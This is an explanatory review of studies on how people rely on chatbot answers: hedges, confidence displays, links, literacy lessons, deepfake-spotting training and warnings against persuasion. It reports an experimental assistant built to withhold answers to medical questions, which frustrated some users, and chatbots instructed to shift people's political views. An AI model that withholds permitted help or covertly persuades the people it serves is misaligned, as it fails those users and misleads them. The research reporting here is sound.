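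On a yes-or-no question, anyone who rejects a wrong answer ends up with the right one. If the chatbot is right with probability $p$, and the person accepts a share $a$ of its right answers and a share $b$ of its wrong ones, the share they get right is

$$pa + (1-p)(1-b)$$

In the example this comes to 78%. Suppose a warning makes the person more suspicious of everything, so they accept only 64 of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones. Over-reliance falls to 60%, but they get only 72% right. A good design has to help people tell right answers from wrong ones, or send them somewhere they can check.

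### Sources and explanations

In August 2024, Kim and colleagues gave 308 Americans eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. They had picked questions that most people in a trial run got wrong. A fictional AI system called Theta answered half the questions correctly. Its answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the web.

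| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Questions people got right | The same if Theta were right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people more willing to accept Theta's answers, whether right or wrong. Links made them accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones.

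The last column applies the formula above and assumes people would treat a more accurate Theta the same way. Links alone did best when Theta was right half the time. If it were right more than about 57% of the time, links with an explanation would do better, because there would be fewer wrong answers for the explanation to make convincing. The best design may therefore depend on how accurate the system is.

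Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link got the question right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but didn't open any. Even those who opened one usually stayed with the wrong answer. Opening links may not explain the whole difference between the groups, because careful people may be more likely to open them.

These links were also better than many that people see in practice. They led to real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate, whereas Agnoli and colleagues found that many links in Google's health summaries don't support the statement beside them. Adding links also raised people's confidence in their own answers from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7 when Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, although most of those answers were still wrong.

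Some wrong explanations contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil, in support of a yes answer, put the country's population at about 213 million and South America's at about 430 million, which is roughly half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could highlight such contradictions, which seems worthwhile because many people missed them or didn't mind them.

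Asking the chatbot to defend its answer did little good. The 16 people who used ChatGPT went through their questions again with suggested prompts, such as asking how confident it was or why it might be wrong. They submitted the same answer in 44 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 and fell in 8.

### What readers can't see

The probabilities a language model assigns to possible words contain some information about whether its answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of that information reaches the reader. Their 301 participants read models' answers to exam and trivia questions and estimated the chance that each was correct.

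The researchers compared readers with models by measuring how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher score than a wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The rate was 75% to 78% for the models' own probabilities and about 60% for readers who saw ordinary explanations. On the exam questions, readers erred mostly by overestimating the models' accuracy.

Longer explanations raised readers' confidence without making them any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. GPT-3.5's long explanations were about 115 words long and its short ones 34. Readers may therefore trust a chatbot more than they should when it pads its answers.

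The researchers also had the models begin their answers with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". They then kept only the ratings for answers whose wording happened to match the model's probability, to simulate a chatbot that always used the appropriate phrase. With matched wording, readers were better at judging the models' accuracy and at telling right answers from wrong ones.

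But readers' own answers to the exam questions didn't improve. Readers had to rely on what they knew and what the model told them, and most knew little about the subjects, so learning that an answer was doubtful didn't necessarily help them find a better one. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time.

### "I'm not sure, but…"

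Kim and colleagues ran an earlier experiment in September 2023 for *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024). They gave 404 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. Three groups saw answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot, half of which were wrong. For two of these groups, half the answers opened with a hedge, either personal ("I'm not sure, but…") or impersonal ("There is uncertainty, but…"). A fourth group had no AI answers, and nearly everyone in it searched the web.

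| Group | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | AI accuracy at which users would match the group without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% | – |
| AI, no hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% | 75% |
| AI, impersonal hedges | 88.7% | 40.1% | 69% |
| AI, personal hedges | 90.2% | 47.8% | 58% |

The last column is calculated from the first two, again assuming that people's behaviour wouldn't change with the AI's accuracy. Without hedges, the AI would have to be right about three-quarters of the time before its users did as well as people searching for themselves. With personal hedges, it could be right considerably less often. The researchers hadn't planned the split between right and wrong answers, so the exact figures need confirming. Overall accuracy, which they had planned to compare, was 72.8% with personal hedges and 63.9% with none.

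The researchers had placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate which answers were wrong. It probably helped by making people check. In the group with personal hedges, people reported using their own web search for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of the others. A search tends to confirm a right answer and expose a wrong one, so checking does less harm than rejecting whatever sounds doubtful. Hedges on correct answers still lowered people's accuracy, especially impersonal hedges. When the AI was right, people in the impersonal-hedge group were correct 83.1% of the time with a hedge and 94.8% without one.

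Personal hedges also made people less inclined to use the system, lowering their average score on this measure from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5. One participant called its answers "very non-committal". Adding hedges may therefore help a company's users but also drive some of them away.

### Colouring the doubtful figures

People can't tell from a hedge at the start of an answer which part to check. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) tried marking individual numbers instead in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*. Participants had to choose the better of two cars for a delivery business by dividing each car's cargo space by its length.

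In a first experiment, 90 people used either ordinary search or an AI search tool. The AI users took about half as long (1.6 minutes per task against 3.4) and did about as well on the easy comparisons. The last comparison included the Toyota 4Runner, for which the tool often gave the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of down. On that comparison, 47% of the AI users chose correctly, compared with 93% of those using ordinary search. The two groups rated their tools equally reliable.

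Most of the AI users who went wrong had asked a single question, often by pasting in the whole task. The 11 who split the task into four or more smaller questions all received accurate figures and chose correctly. Mayerhofer and colleagues had noticed that people break problems up less often with a chatbot than with a search engine.

In the second experiment, 120 people used a similar tool. One group saw plain text. For another, the tool coloured a measurement red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less, and green otherwise. For a third, it used only the red. On the hard comparison, 26% of the plain-text group chose correctly, compared with 58% of those who saw both colours and 53% of those who saw only red.

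People who saw colours also checked more often when the figures were likely to be wrong. Among those who began by asking for the full comparison, 5 of 24 followed up when the figures were right, compared with 15 of 31 on the hard task, where the figures were often wrong.

The conditions were unusually favourable because the researchers had supplied the model with the correct measurements for every question except the first one on the hard task. Red was therefore likely to mark a real error, and asking again would fix it. In everyday use, a model can assign a high probability to a false figure, and asking again may produce the same mistake.

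### Recent tests of confidence displays

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested more realistic displays and found that the benefit largely disappeared. The study gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from a language model, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants saw either no measure of uncertainty, one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or shading on individual words. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

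Shading individual words according to the model's probability for each one made people agree with the AI more. The car study also used these probabilities, but coloured only the measurements on which the decision depended. Most words in a sentence are easy to predict whether or not the sentence is true, so an answer with only a few red words may look as though it has passed a test.

Showing uncertainty scores for each step of the argument had the side effect that people searched the web and opened links less often, apparently because they treated the scores as a substitute for checking. The researchers hadn't selected the scores for quality, and such scores often show low uncertainty when the answer is wrong. Displaying them can therefore discourage people from making the checks that would reveal these mistakes.

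Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, ran a much larger experiment, with 5,151 AI users in the United States. Several of the researchers worked at Meta at the time. Each participant saw a screenshot of one answer, either right or wrong, with a confidence display, source icons, both or neither. One wrong answer recommended watering a snake plant every day, and another overstated the starting dose of a blood pressure drug fivefold.

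In one experiment, participants rated right answers 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy and wrong ones 3.63. Among those who saw a confidence display, ratings differed by 0.15 points between answers shown with high and low confidence. This was about the same as the gap between right and wrong answers, even though the researchers had assigned confidence levels without regard to whether the answers were right. Differences between the types of display were very small and disappeared once participants learned the correct answer. Participants who learned that an answer was wrong lost more trust if it had been shown with high confidence than if it had been shown with low confidence. Participants could not check the answers and did not have to act on them, so the experiment measured their impressions of the answers rather than their reliance on them.

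The team's interviews with eight AI users help explain why showing a percentage has so little effect. Some thought 85% confidence meant an 85% chance of being right. Others took it to mean that 85% of the answer was accurate, or that 85% of it came from the source. One assumed high confidence meant the system had already double-checked, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between meanings during the interview.

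### Notices that never change

The simplest design is a standing notice that the chatbot can make mistakes. Villavicencio and colleagues observe that these notices appear across the major platforms and that users often accept wrong answers anyway. The notices aren't enough to prevent this, but people might accept even more wrong answers without them.

A notice that appears under every answer can't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. It can make them more suspicious in general, like the warning in the example of 100 questions, or prompt them to check. The random hedges in *I'm Not Sure, But…* did prompt checking, but they appeared at the start of an answer and only some of the time. People probably stop noticing a notice that never changes. More specific text may work better, since Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment in which disclaimers about a model's limitations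 reduced excessive trust.

The Ad Council, an American non-profit that makes public service advertising, asked more than 1,500 people in its *GenAI Study* which statements they would find helpful inside an AI product. The best-rated statements mentioned users' feedback and improvements to the product, and stated its limits without dwelling on them. These ratings may have little to do with whether a statement makes people check an answer. A statement about product improvements could even reassure someone reading a wrong answer.

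### An assistant that won't give the answer

*Can You Tell Me?* presents a chatbot that coaches people as they search. The chatbot asked users how they would judge a source and suggested methods such as lateral reading, but it refused to answer the medical question itself. In the test, 261 people each had to answer one of three health questions taken from Mayerhofer and colleagues.

| What people used | Answered correctly | Opened at least one search result |
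|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search results | 65.9% | 85.2% |
| Results with a deliberately wrong AI summary | 43.2% | 64.2% |
| The same wrong summary, plus the assistant | 52.2% | 42.4% |

The wrong summary clearly did harm. The assistant may have undone some of it, but with groups of 81 and 92 people, a nine-point gap could easily be chance. People who opened a search result were right 62.0% of the time, compared with 40.0% for those who didn't, and the people with the assistant opened the fewest results. They spent about three minutes talking to it, nearly always before they searched. The researchers had paid them for a task meant to take seven minutes, so many may have felt they had done enough.

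Some participants liked being made to think. Others wanted an answer, and one complained that "if i knew that i wouldnt need you". The assistant also couldn't see what people had searched for or which pages they had opened. An assistant that could see this might point out, for example, that the summary disagreed with the third search result. People could read that message in seconds and have time to open the page.

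### Checking against speed

People choose AI mainly because it is fast, and checking uses up the time they save. In the experiment with Theta, people spent 2.11 minutes on a question when they opened a link and 1.08 minutes when they didn't. In the medical experiment, people with unhedged AI answers took longer than those without AI (2.13 minutes compared with 1.57) and got fewer questions right.

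People find errors faster with a selective warning than with a general one. Suppose that checking an answer takes a minute and always shows whether it is right. Someone who checks all 100 answers in the earlier example spends 100 minutes finding 20 errors, or five minutes per error. If a display flags 30 answers, 15 of them wrong, checking only those takes two minutes per error. But the person misses the other five errors, and may trust those answers more because they weren't flagged.

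Current products mostly leave people to decide what to check. Warren and colleagues describe links as a common feature of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and Steyvers and colleagues noted in 2024 that companies don't usually show users the model's probabilities. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American AI users, and 79% said it would be important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident about health or medical advice. Yet one of their least common ways of checking answers was to ask the chatbot how confident it was.

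In its guidance for designers, which draws on the research into hedging, Microsoft suggests phrases such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…" and "I am 60% confident that…". It also warns that attempts to reduce over-reliance can backfire, so designers should test them with the product's users. Testing is particularly important for the percentage, because a user who thinks it means that 60% of the answer is accurate will look for the wrong kind of error.

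## Teaching people to judge AI output

However a company designs its AI's answers, people still have to decide which ones to check and how. Teachers and researchers have tried to improve those decisions with lessons, practice and short warnings. It is fairly easy to make people more suspicious of AI, but harder to make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones, or real pictures from fakes.

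### More suspicious or more discerning

Researchers separate the two by measuring discernment, which is the mean belief in true items minus the mean belief in false ones:

$$D = \bar{B}_{\text{true}} - \bar{B}_{\text{false}}$$

Suppose that people rate claims from 1 (not at all believable) to 7 (completely believable), before and after one of two courses:

| | Before | After course A | After course B |
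|---|---|---|---|
| Mean belief in true claims | 5.0 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Mean belief in false claims | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Discernment | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

Both courses reduce belief in false claims by 0.6 points, but course A reduces belief in true claims by just as much. Measuring only belief in false claims would therefore make the courses look equally good, even though course A's students have become more suspicious and no better at telling true from false. For pictures, the equivalent measure of this ability is the share of real ones that people call real minus the share of fakes they call real.

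Urging people to be sceptical of AI advice didn't improve their performance and tended to worsen it in two experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI* describes the experiments, in which people classified images with advice from an AI system that became less reliable as they went along.

### Checking a claim outside the chatbot

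Lateral reading is the best-established skill that teachers can offer. In a high-school trial from before the chatbot era, whose abstract beSpacific reposted, 271 students whose teachers gave them six one-hour lessons over three months improved more at judging online content than 228 students in ordinary classes. A typical exercise might use a video like the one mentioned in Digital Inquiry Group's *College students are bombarded by misinformation*, which supposedly showed American voter fraud but was shot in Russia. A search with a few well-chosen keywords would have shown where it was filmed.

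A popular version called SIFT breaks the skill into four steps: stop, investigate the source, find better coverage, and trace the claim to its origin. Suppose that a chatbot says a juice detox clears toxins from the liver, and links to a web page. A learner could apply the steps like this:

1. Stop before buying any juice, and decide whether the claim matters enough to check.
2. Search for what others say about the linked site, since the chatbot itself has no expertise to investigate. The site may turn out to sell juice.
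3. Search for the claim separately, and see what a health service says about it.
4. Open the linked page and look for the sentence that supports the claim. If the page cites a study, find out what the study measured.

Half the participants in the Technion study opened Bing-Chat's links, which is part of the fourth step, but none of them did the second step. The third step is the most likely to reveal something the chatbot left out.

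In Digital Inquiry Group's school lesson *AI Chatbot Claims*, students learn how chatbots produce information and then check a chatbot's claims by lateral reading. The high-school trial is only indirect evidence for such lessons, because its students learned to judge web content, which usually has an author or publisher to look up.

A chatbot could take people through the checks, but they may not learn to do them alone. *Althea* (2026) describes a month-long study by Rani and colleagues in which people discussed news stories with a persuasive AI system that helped verify them. People judged stories much more accurately with its help. But after four weeks, the 67 people who finished the study were less accurate without help than they had been at the start, mainly because they had become worse at detecting fake news.

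### Explaining how language models work

A short explanation of how chatbots work has done little good on its own, even though many people misunderstand them and think they look up their answers. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of school to read one of two texts. One gave only general information about ChatGPT. The other, which took about three and a half minutes longer to read, also explained that ChatGPT predicts the next piece of text, showed screenshots of hallucinations and gave tips on using it. The students then solved eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong.

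| | General text | Text on how ChatGPT works |
|---|---|---|
| Correct suggestions accepted | 80.9% | 63.2% |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Difference | 25.0 points | 14.5 points |

The drop in the number of correct suggestions students accepted was statistically significant, while the drop in wrong ones was too small to distinguish from chance. If anything, the lesson did more harm than course A above, though 36 students are too few to settle the matter. Those who read the longer text also felt better informed about how to use ChatGPT, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on what learners say.

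A longer lesson with practice had better results. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave a two-hour workshop to pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. The pupils learned how language models write and why they fail. In small groups, they then predicted whether a question would get a useful answer, tried it on a chatbot, and revised it if the answer wasn't useful.

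Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who hadn't attended worked on six science problems with a chatbot. The researchers suggested a question to ask for each problem, but half of the suggestions left out details that the chatbot needed. Workshop pupils used 51.5% of these vague questions, compared with 66.7% in the other group. When they used one, they followed up 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the other group. They used the good questions almost as often as the other group did, so they weren't rejecting everything. Their final answers were also modestly better.

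The school's timetable decided which classes attended, so the groups may have differed from the start. Another 27 pupils took the workshop but missed the test. The researchers didn't teach pupils to check answers against outside sources or measure whether they did, so a pupil could have done well by getting a fuller answer that was still wrong.

People can also learn when not to ask ChatGPT. *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically* (Ayre, Taba and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 592 Australian adults who had used ChatGPT but had no university education. Some saw an animation or a set of images about asking ChatGPT health questions. On a five-point scale, average intention to use ChatGPT in riskier situations was 2.42 after the animation and 2.69 after the images, compared with 3.12 among people who saw neither. Intention to use it in low-risk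 situations didn't change, so the caution was selective, unlike that of the Estonian students. The trial didn't measure whether people's actual use of ChatGPT changed.

Questionnaires are a weak test of this kind of teaching. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), learners acted as a language model being trained. They scored higher than a control group on an AI literacy scale (55.2 against 51.4), but no better on its items about AI persuasion. In the French study, pupils' ratings of their own knowledge and habits didn't reliably predict how they used the chatbot. *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of AI courses for teachers, since claims that these courses succeed rely largely on self-reports, knowledge tests and interviews.

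Students can also learn that they should check AI output without learning how to judge what they find. *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026) reports that 91.6% of university students endorsed verifying AI output, but students said they had made less progress in evaluating its accuracy. One student who looked up data and citations in authoritative sources said that "my judgment is not yet that strong".

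Training doesn't fully protect people from being misled by AI errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy programme worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those who received suggestions containing deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those who received sound ones. The course may have helped, but it didn't make them immune. Knowledge can also bring false confidence. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports that people who knew more about AI overestimated their own performance with ChatGPT more than novices did.

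### Learning from feedback

In the experiments reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who were told which of a chatbot's answers were wrong adjusted their reliance on it to match its actual ability. Participants who didn't get this feedback made no significant adjustment, even when the chatbot was consistently wrong. Reliance also tended to be high from the start, at 83% in the first round of one experiment.

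A teacher could have a class ask a chatbot 20 questions with known answers and keep score. The pupils would learn roughly how far to trust that chatbot on that kind of question, but not how to tell which of its later answers are wrong. Outside the classroom, they would rarely get this feedback.

### Practice at spotting fakes

Training in spotting fakes teaches people to look for visible faults. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared five short lessons in an experiment with 1,200 Americans. One group read five hints, for example that people in fake images may have extra fingers or impossible reflections. A second group saw the same hints, each with an example image. A third played a game of clicking on the fault before time ran out. A fourth judged ten images and learned after each one whether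 they were right, and a fifth read how image generators work. Everyone then judged ten fakes and five real photographs, and many returned two weeks later to judge new ones.

The last two columns of the table give discernment in percentage points, calculated from the paper's accuracy figures:

| Lesson | Fakes recognised | Real images recognised | Discernment | Discernment two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
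| None | 61.3% | 84.0% | 45 | 45 |
| Written hints | 68.8% | 83.0% | 52 | 49 |
| Hints with examples | 74.3% | 80.0% | 54 | 49 |
| Game | 65.7% | 81.4% | 47 | 44 |
| Right-or-wrong feedback | 60.0% | 84.3% | 44 | 49 |
| How generators work | 64.5% | 84.0% | 48 | 45 |

Only the two sets of hints significantly improved people's recognition of fakes. Hints with examples raised it by 13 percentage points, but discernment rose by about 9, because people also rejected more real photographs. Geissler and colleagues conclude that the lessons didn't make people more sceptical of real images, but their test was inconclusive and couldn't rule out a drop of up to about 9 points in how often the group that saw examples accepted them. After two weeks, no group was significantly better than the untrained one at recognising fakes.

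Explaining how image generators work did little to help people spot AI-generated images, just as explaining ChatGPT did little to help the Estonian students. The game was not clearly better than reading the hints, although it used the same images and text as the examples.

Training seems to work better when it matches the generator. Guo and colleagues, who had catalogued the faults in fake faces, used that catalogue to train the 524 people in their experiment. Some watched a five-minute video covering all five generators and answered ten practice questions, each followed by an explanation. Others watched a video of one to three minutes about a single generator and answered five questions. Each person was tested on fakes from one generator, which for the second group was the one they had studied. The table shows their accuracy when they judged one face at a time:

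| Generator | General training: before | After | Matched training: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN3 | 65.3% | 72.0% | 65.1% | 79.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 88.0% | 81.2% | 89.4% | 97.4% |
| GPT-5 | 75.1% | 75.7% | 82.0% | 93.9% |

For these three generators, people who had the general training became worse at recognising real photographs, probably because they had learned so many possible faults that they began to see them in real faces. Training matched to the generator did not have this effect, but it is hard to use outside an experiment because people browsing a feed don't know which generator made the images they will see.

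Five months later, 342 of the participants took the test again, and their accuracy hadn't detectably fallen. This is much more encouraging than the two-week result from Geissler and colleagues, but the experiment had no untrained group, so some of the original gain may have come from taking the test twice. The repeat test also used the same pictures as the one straight after training, though accuracy on new pictures was similar. The practice questions with explanations may also have helped participants remember the lessons, which a comparison with an untrained group could show.

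Training sometimes helps people recognise real images more than it helps them catch fakes. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports an experiment in which an expert spent 30 minutes showing intelligence analysts patterns in 50 AI-generated images and seven real ones. The analysts improved mainly at recognising real images, by 14.2 percentage points. The margin of error runs from 0.7 to 27.7 points, so the true gain could be very small. The result is still useful because liars benefit when people wrongly reject genuine evidence.

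All of these experiments used still images. Geissler and colleagues mention earlier research in which both general tips on misinformation and tips on deepfakes made deepfake videos less credible, but believing fakes less doesn't by itself show better discernment. Training people to detect cloned voices by ear looks unpromising, because people are poor at matching even real recordings of the same speaker. Someone who gets an urgent call that sounds like a relative asking for money would do better to hang up and ring the relative's usual number, a form of lateral reading that works however good the clone is.

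### Inoculation

Inoculation, also called prebunking, shows people a weakened example of a manipulation technique before they encounter real uses of it. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) describes an earlier field experiment in which researchers ran 90-second videos as YouTube ads, which about 5.4 million users saw. The videos demonstrated techniques such as scapegoating and emotional language. The hope is that someone who has seen a technique once will recognise it in claims on other subjects.

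In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested a briefing based on 214,646 claims that fact-checkers had examined. The briefing described 13 groups of persuasion strategies, such as borrowed authority and appeals to fear, and participants practised identifying them in three claims. They also read a reminder that a claim can use such a strategy and still be true. For example, a public health agency may rightly use fear to warn people about measles.

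In the experiment, 749 American adults received this briefing, one of three others or no briefing. Each person then rated 20 claims on a seven-point scale. All the false claims were AI-generated. The full briefing increased discernment by 0.23 points compared with no briefing, but the difference was not statistically significant. The gain was 0.42 points on unfamiliar claims (confidence interval 0.03 to 0.80) and close to zero on familiar ones. Unlike course A, the briefing did not change belief in true claims.

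Gains on unfamiliar claims are the most useful, because people have no other knowledge to judge them by. But even after the briefing, people named one of the strategies in only 4.1% of their explanations of how they rated false claims, compared with 1.3% without it. The researchers also cite a reanalysis of games designed to inoculate players against misinformation, which found that players became more sceptical but no better at telling true from false.

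A chatbot can also manipulate people in conversation, and a short warning seems to help against that. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) report two experiments in which 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Some first read a few sentences explaining that chatbots can make honest mistakes, that someone can prompt them to persuade, and that they may then present only one side.

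Without a warning, people moved an average of 8.4 points out of 100 towards the chatbot's position. The warnings cut this change by 48%, with a margin of error from 37% to 60%. Averaged in points instead of percentages, the reduction was about 2 points. Telling people which way the chatbot would argue made no detectable difference beyond the general warning. People's trust in generative AI as a whole didn't fall significantly.

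Gallegos and colleagues found that messages were just as persuasive when labeled as AI-generated. The label identified the source, whereas this warning gave people a reason to question the message's purpose. But every chatbot in these experiments was set up to persuade, so the results don't show whether the warning makes people more discerning or just harder to persuade. Testing that would require including chatbots that give balanced, accurate information. The experiments also measured opinions right after the conversation, so it is unclear whether the protection lasts until someone's next chat.

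### Fitting help to the information mode

Participants in these experiments had little to do except judge what was in front of them. Xu and colleagues object that people are rarely in that frame of mind online. In their own study, participants vetted sources in only two of seven information modes and spent little time in those two. Someone who knows SIFT well may never think to use it on a funny video. Geissler and colleagues cite an experiment in which only 2% of participants examined images systematically, for example by zooming in, without being told to.

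Xu and colleagues argue that people who are relaxing will ignore a reminder to check facts, or become irritated and stop paying attention. They propose fitting help to the mode a person is in. In follow-up interviews, they showed participants ideas such as a mock-up of a fact-checking note. Participants generally found a warning banner annoying because it interrupted what they were doing. They liked a note about accuracy inside the AI's answer, especially when preparing for a debate or making a big decision.

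People in those interviews only said what they would welcome, and Xu and colleagues leave the testing to future research. None of the training experiments described here tested the proposal either. A test could ask some people to browse for fun and others to prepare for an argument, give each person help that either suits the task or doesn't, and compare their discernment. The YouTube videos reached people who were there to watch something else, but that doesn't show that matched help works better.

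To use the idea, a platform would also have to detect which mode someone is in. Xu and colleagues suggest looking for digital signs of it. People might reasonably object to an app that monitors their mood, even to choose a better warning.

### Who should do the work

Critics of training say it leaves individuals to cope with problems that companies create. A firm can release a new generator that makes last year's lessons useless, and millions of people then have to learn new ones. *Conversations over Clicks* (2025) adds that when students skip checks, teachers have to do them while marking, and there are far fewer teachers than students. One of its researchers knew AI well and avoided many false answers, but the paper concludes that this competence wasn't "foolproof" against chatbots designed to seem human. MIT Media Lab, discussing the month-long study of news verification, likewise puts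 responsibility on how AI systems are designed and used. It argues that a system is likely to strengthen people's own judgement only if it guides them through the reasoning instead of handing them a verdict.

The case for training is that institutional measures can leave people with little say. Xu and colleagues make this criticism of research that treats trust in AI as a matter for technology and regulation alone. Users can't decide what a platform labels or recommends, and may never learn why a post disappeared. If they can check a claim themselves, they don't have to wait for a company to act or accept its verdict. But Xu and colleagues also criticise approaches that treat judgement as a purely individual skill, because these ignore the friends, habits and pressures that shape what people believe.

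Companies are better placed to handle some problems, and users to handle others. If a health summary leaves out the symptom that means a child needs a hospital, the parent can't be expected to notice, but the company can correct it for everyone. If a friend forwards a clip in a private chat with its label cropped off, a moderator is unlikely to see it, so the recipient has to decide whether to pass it on.
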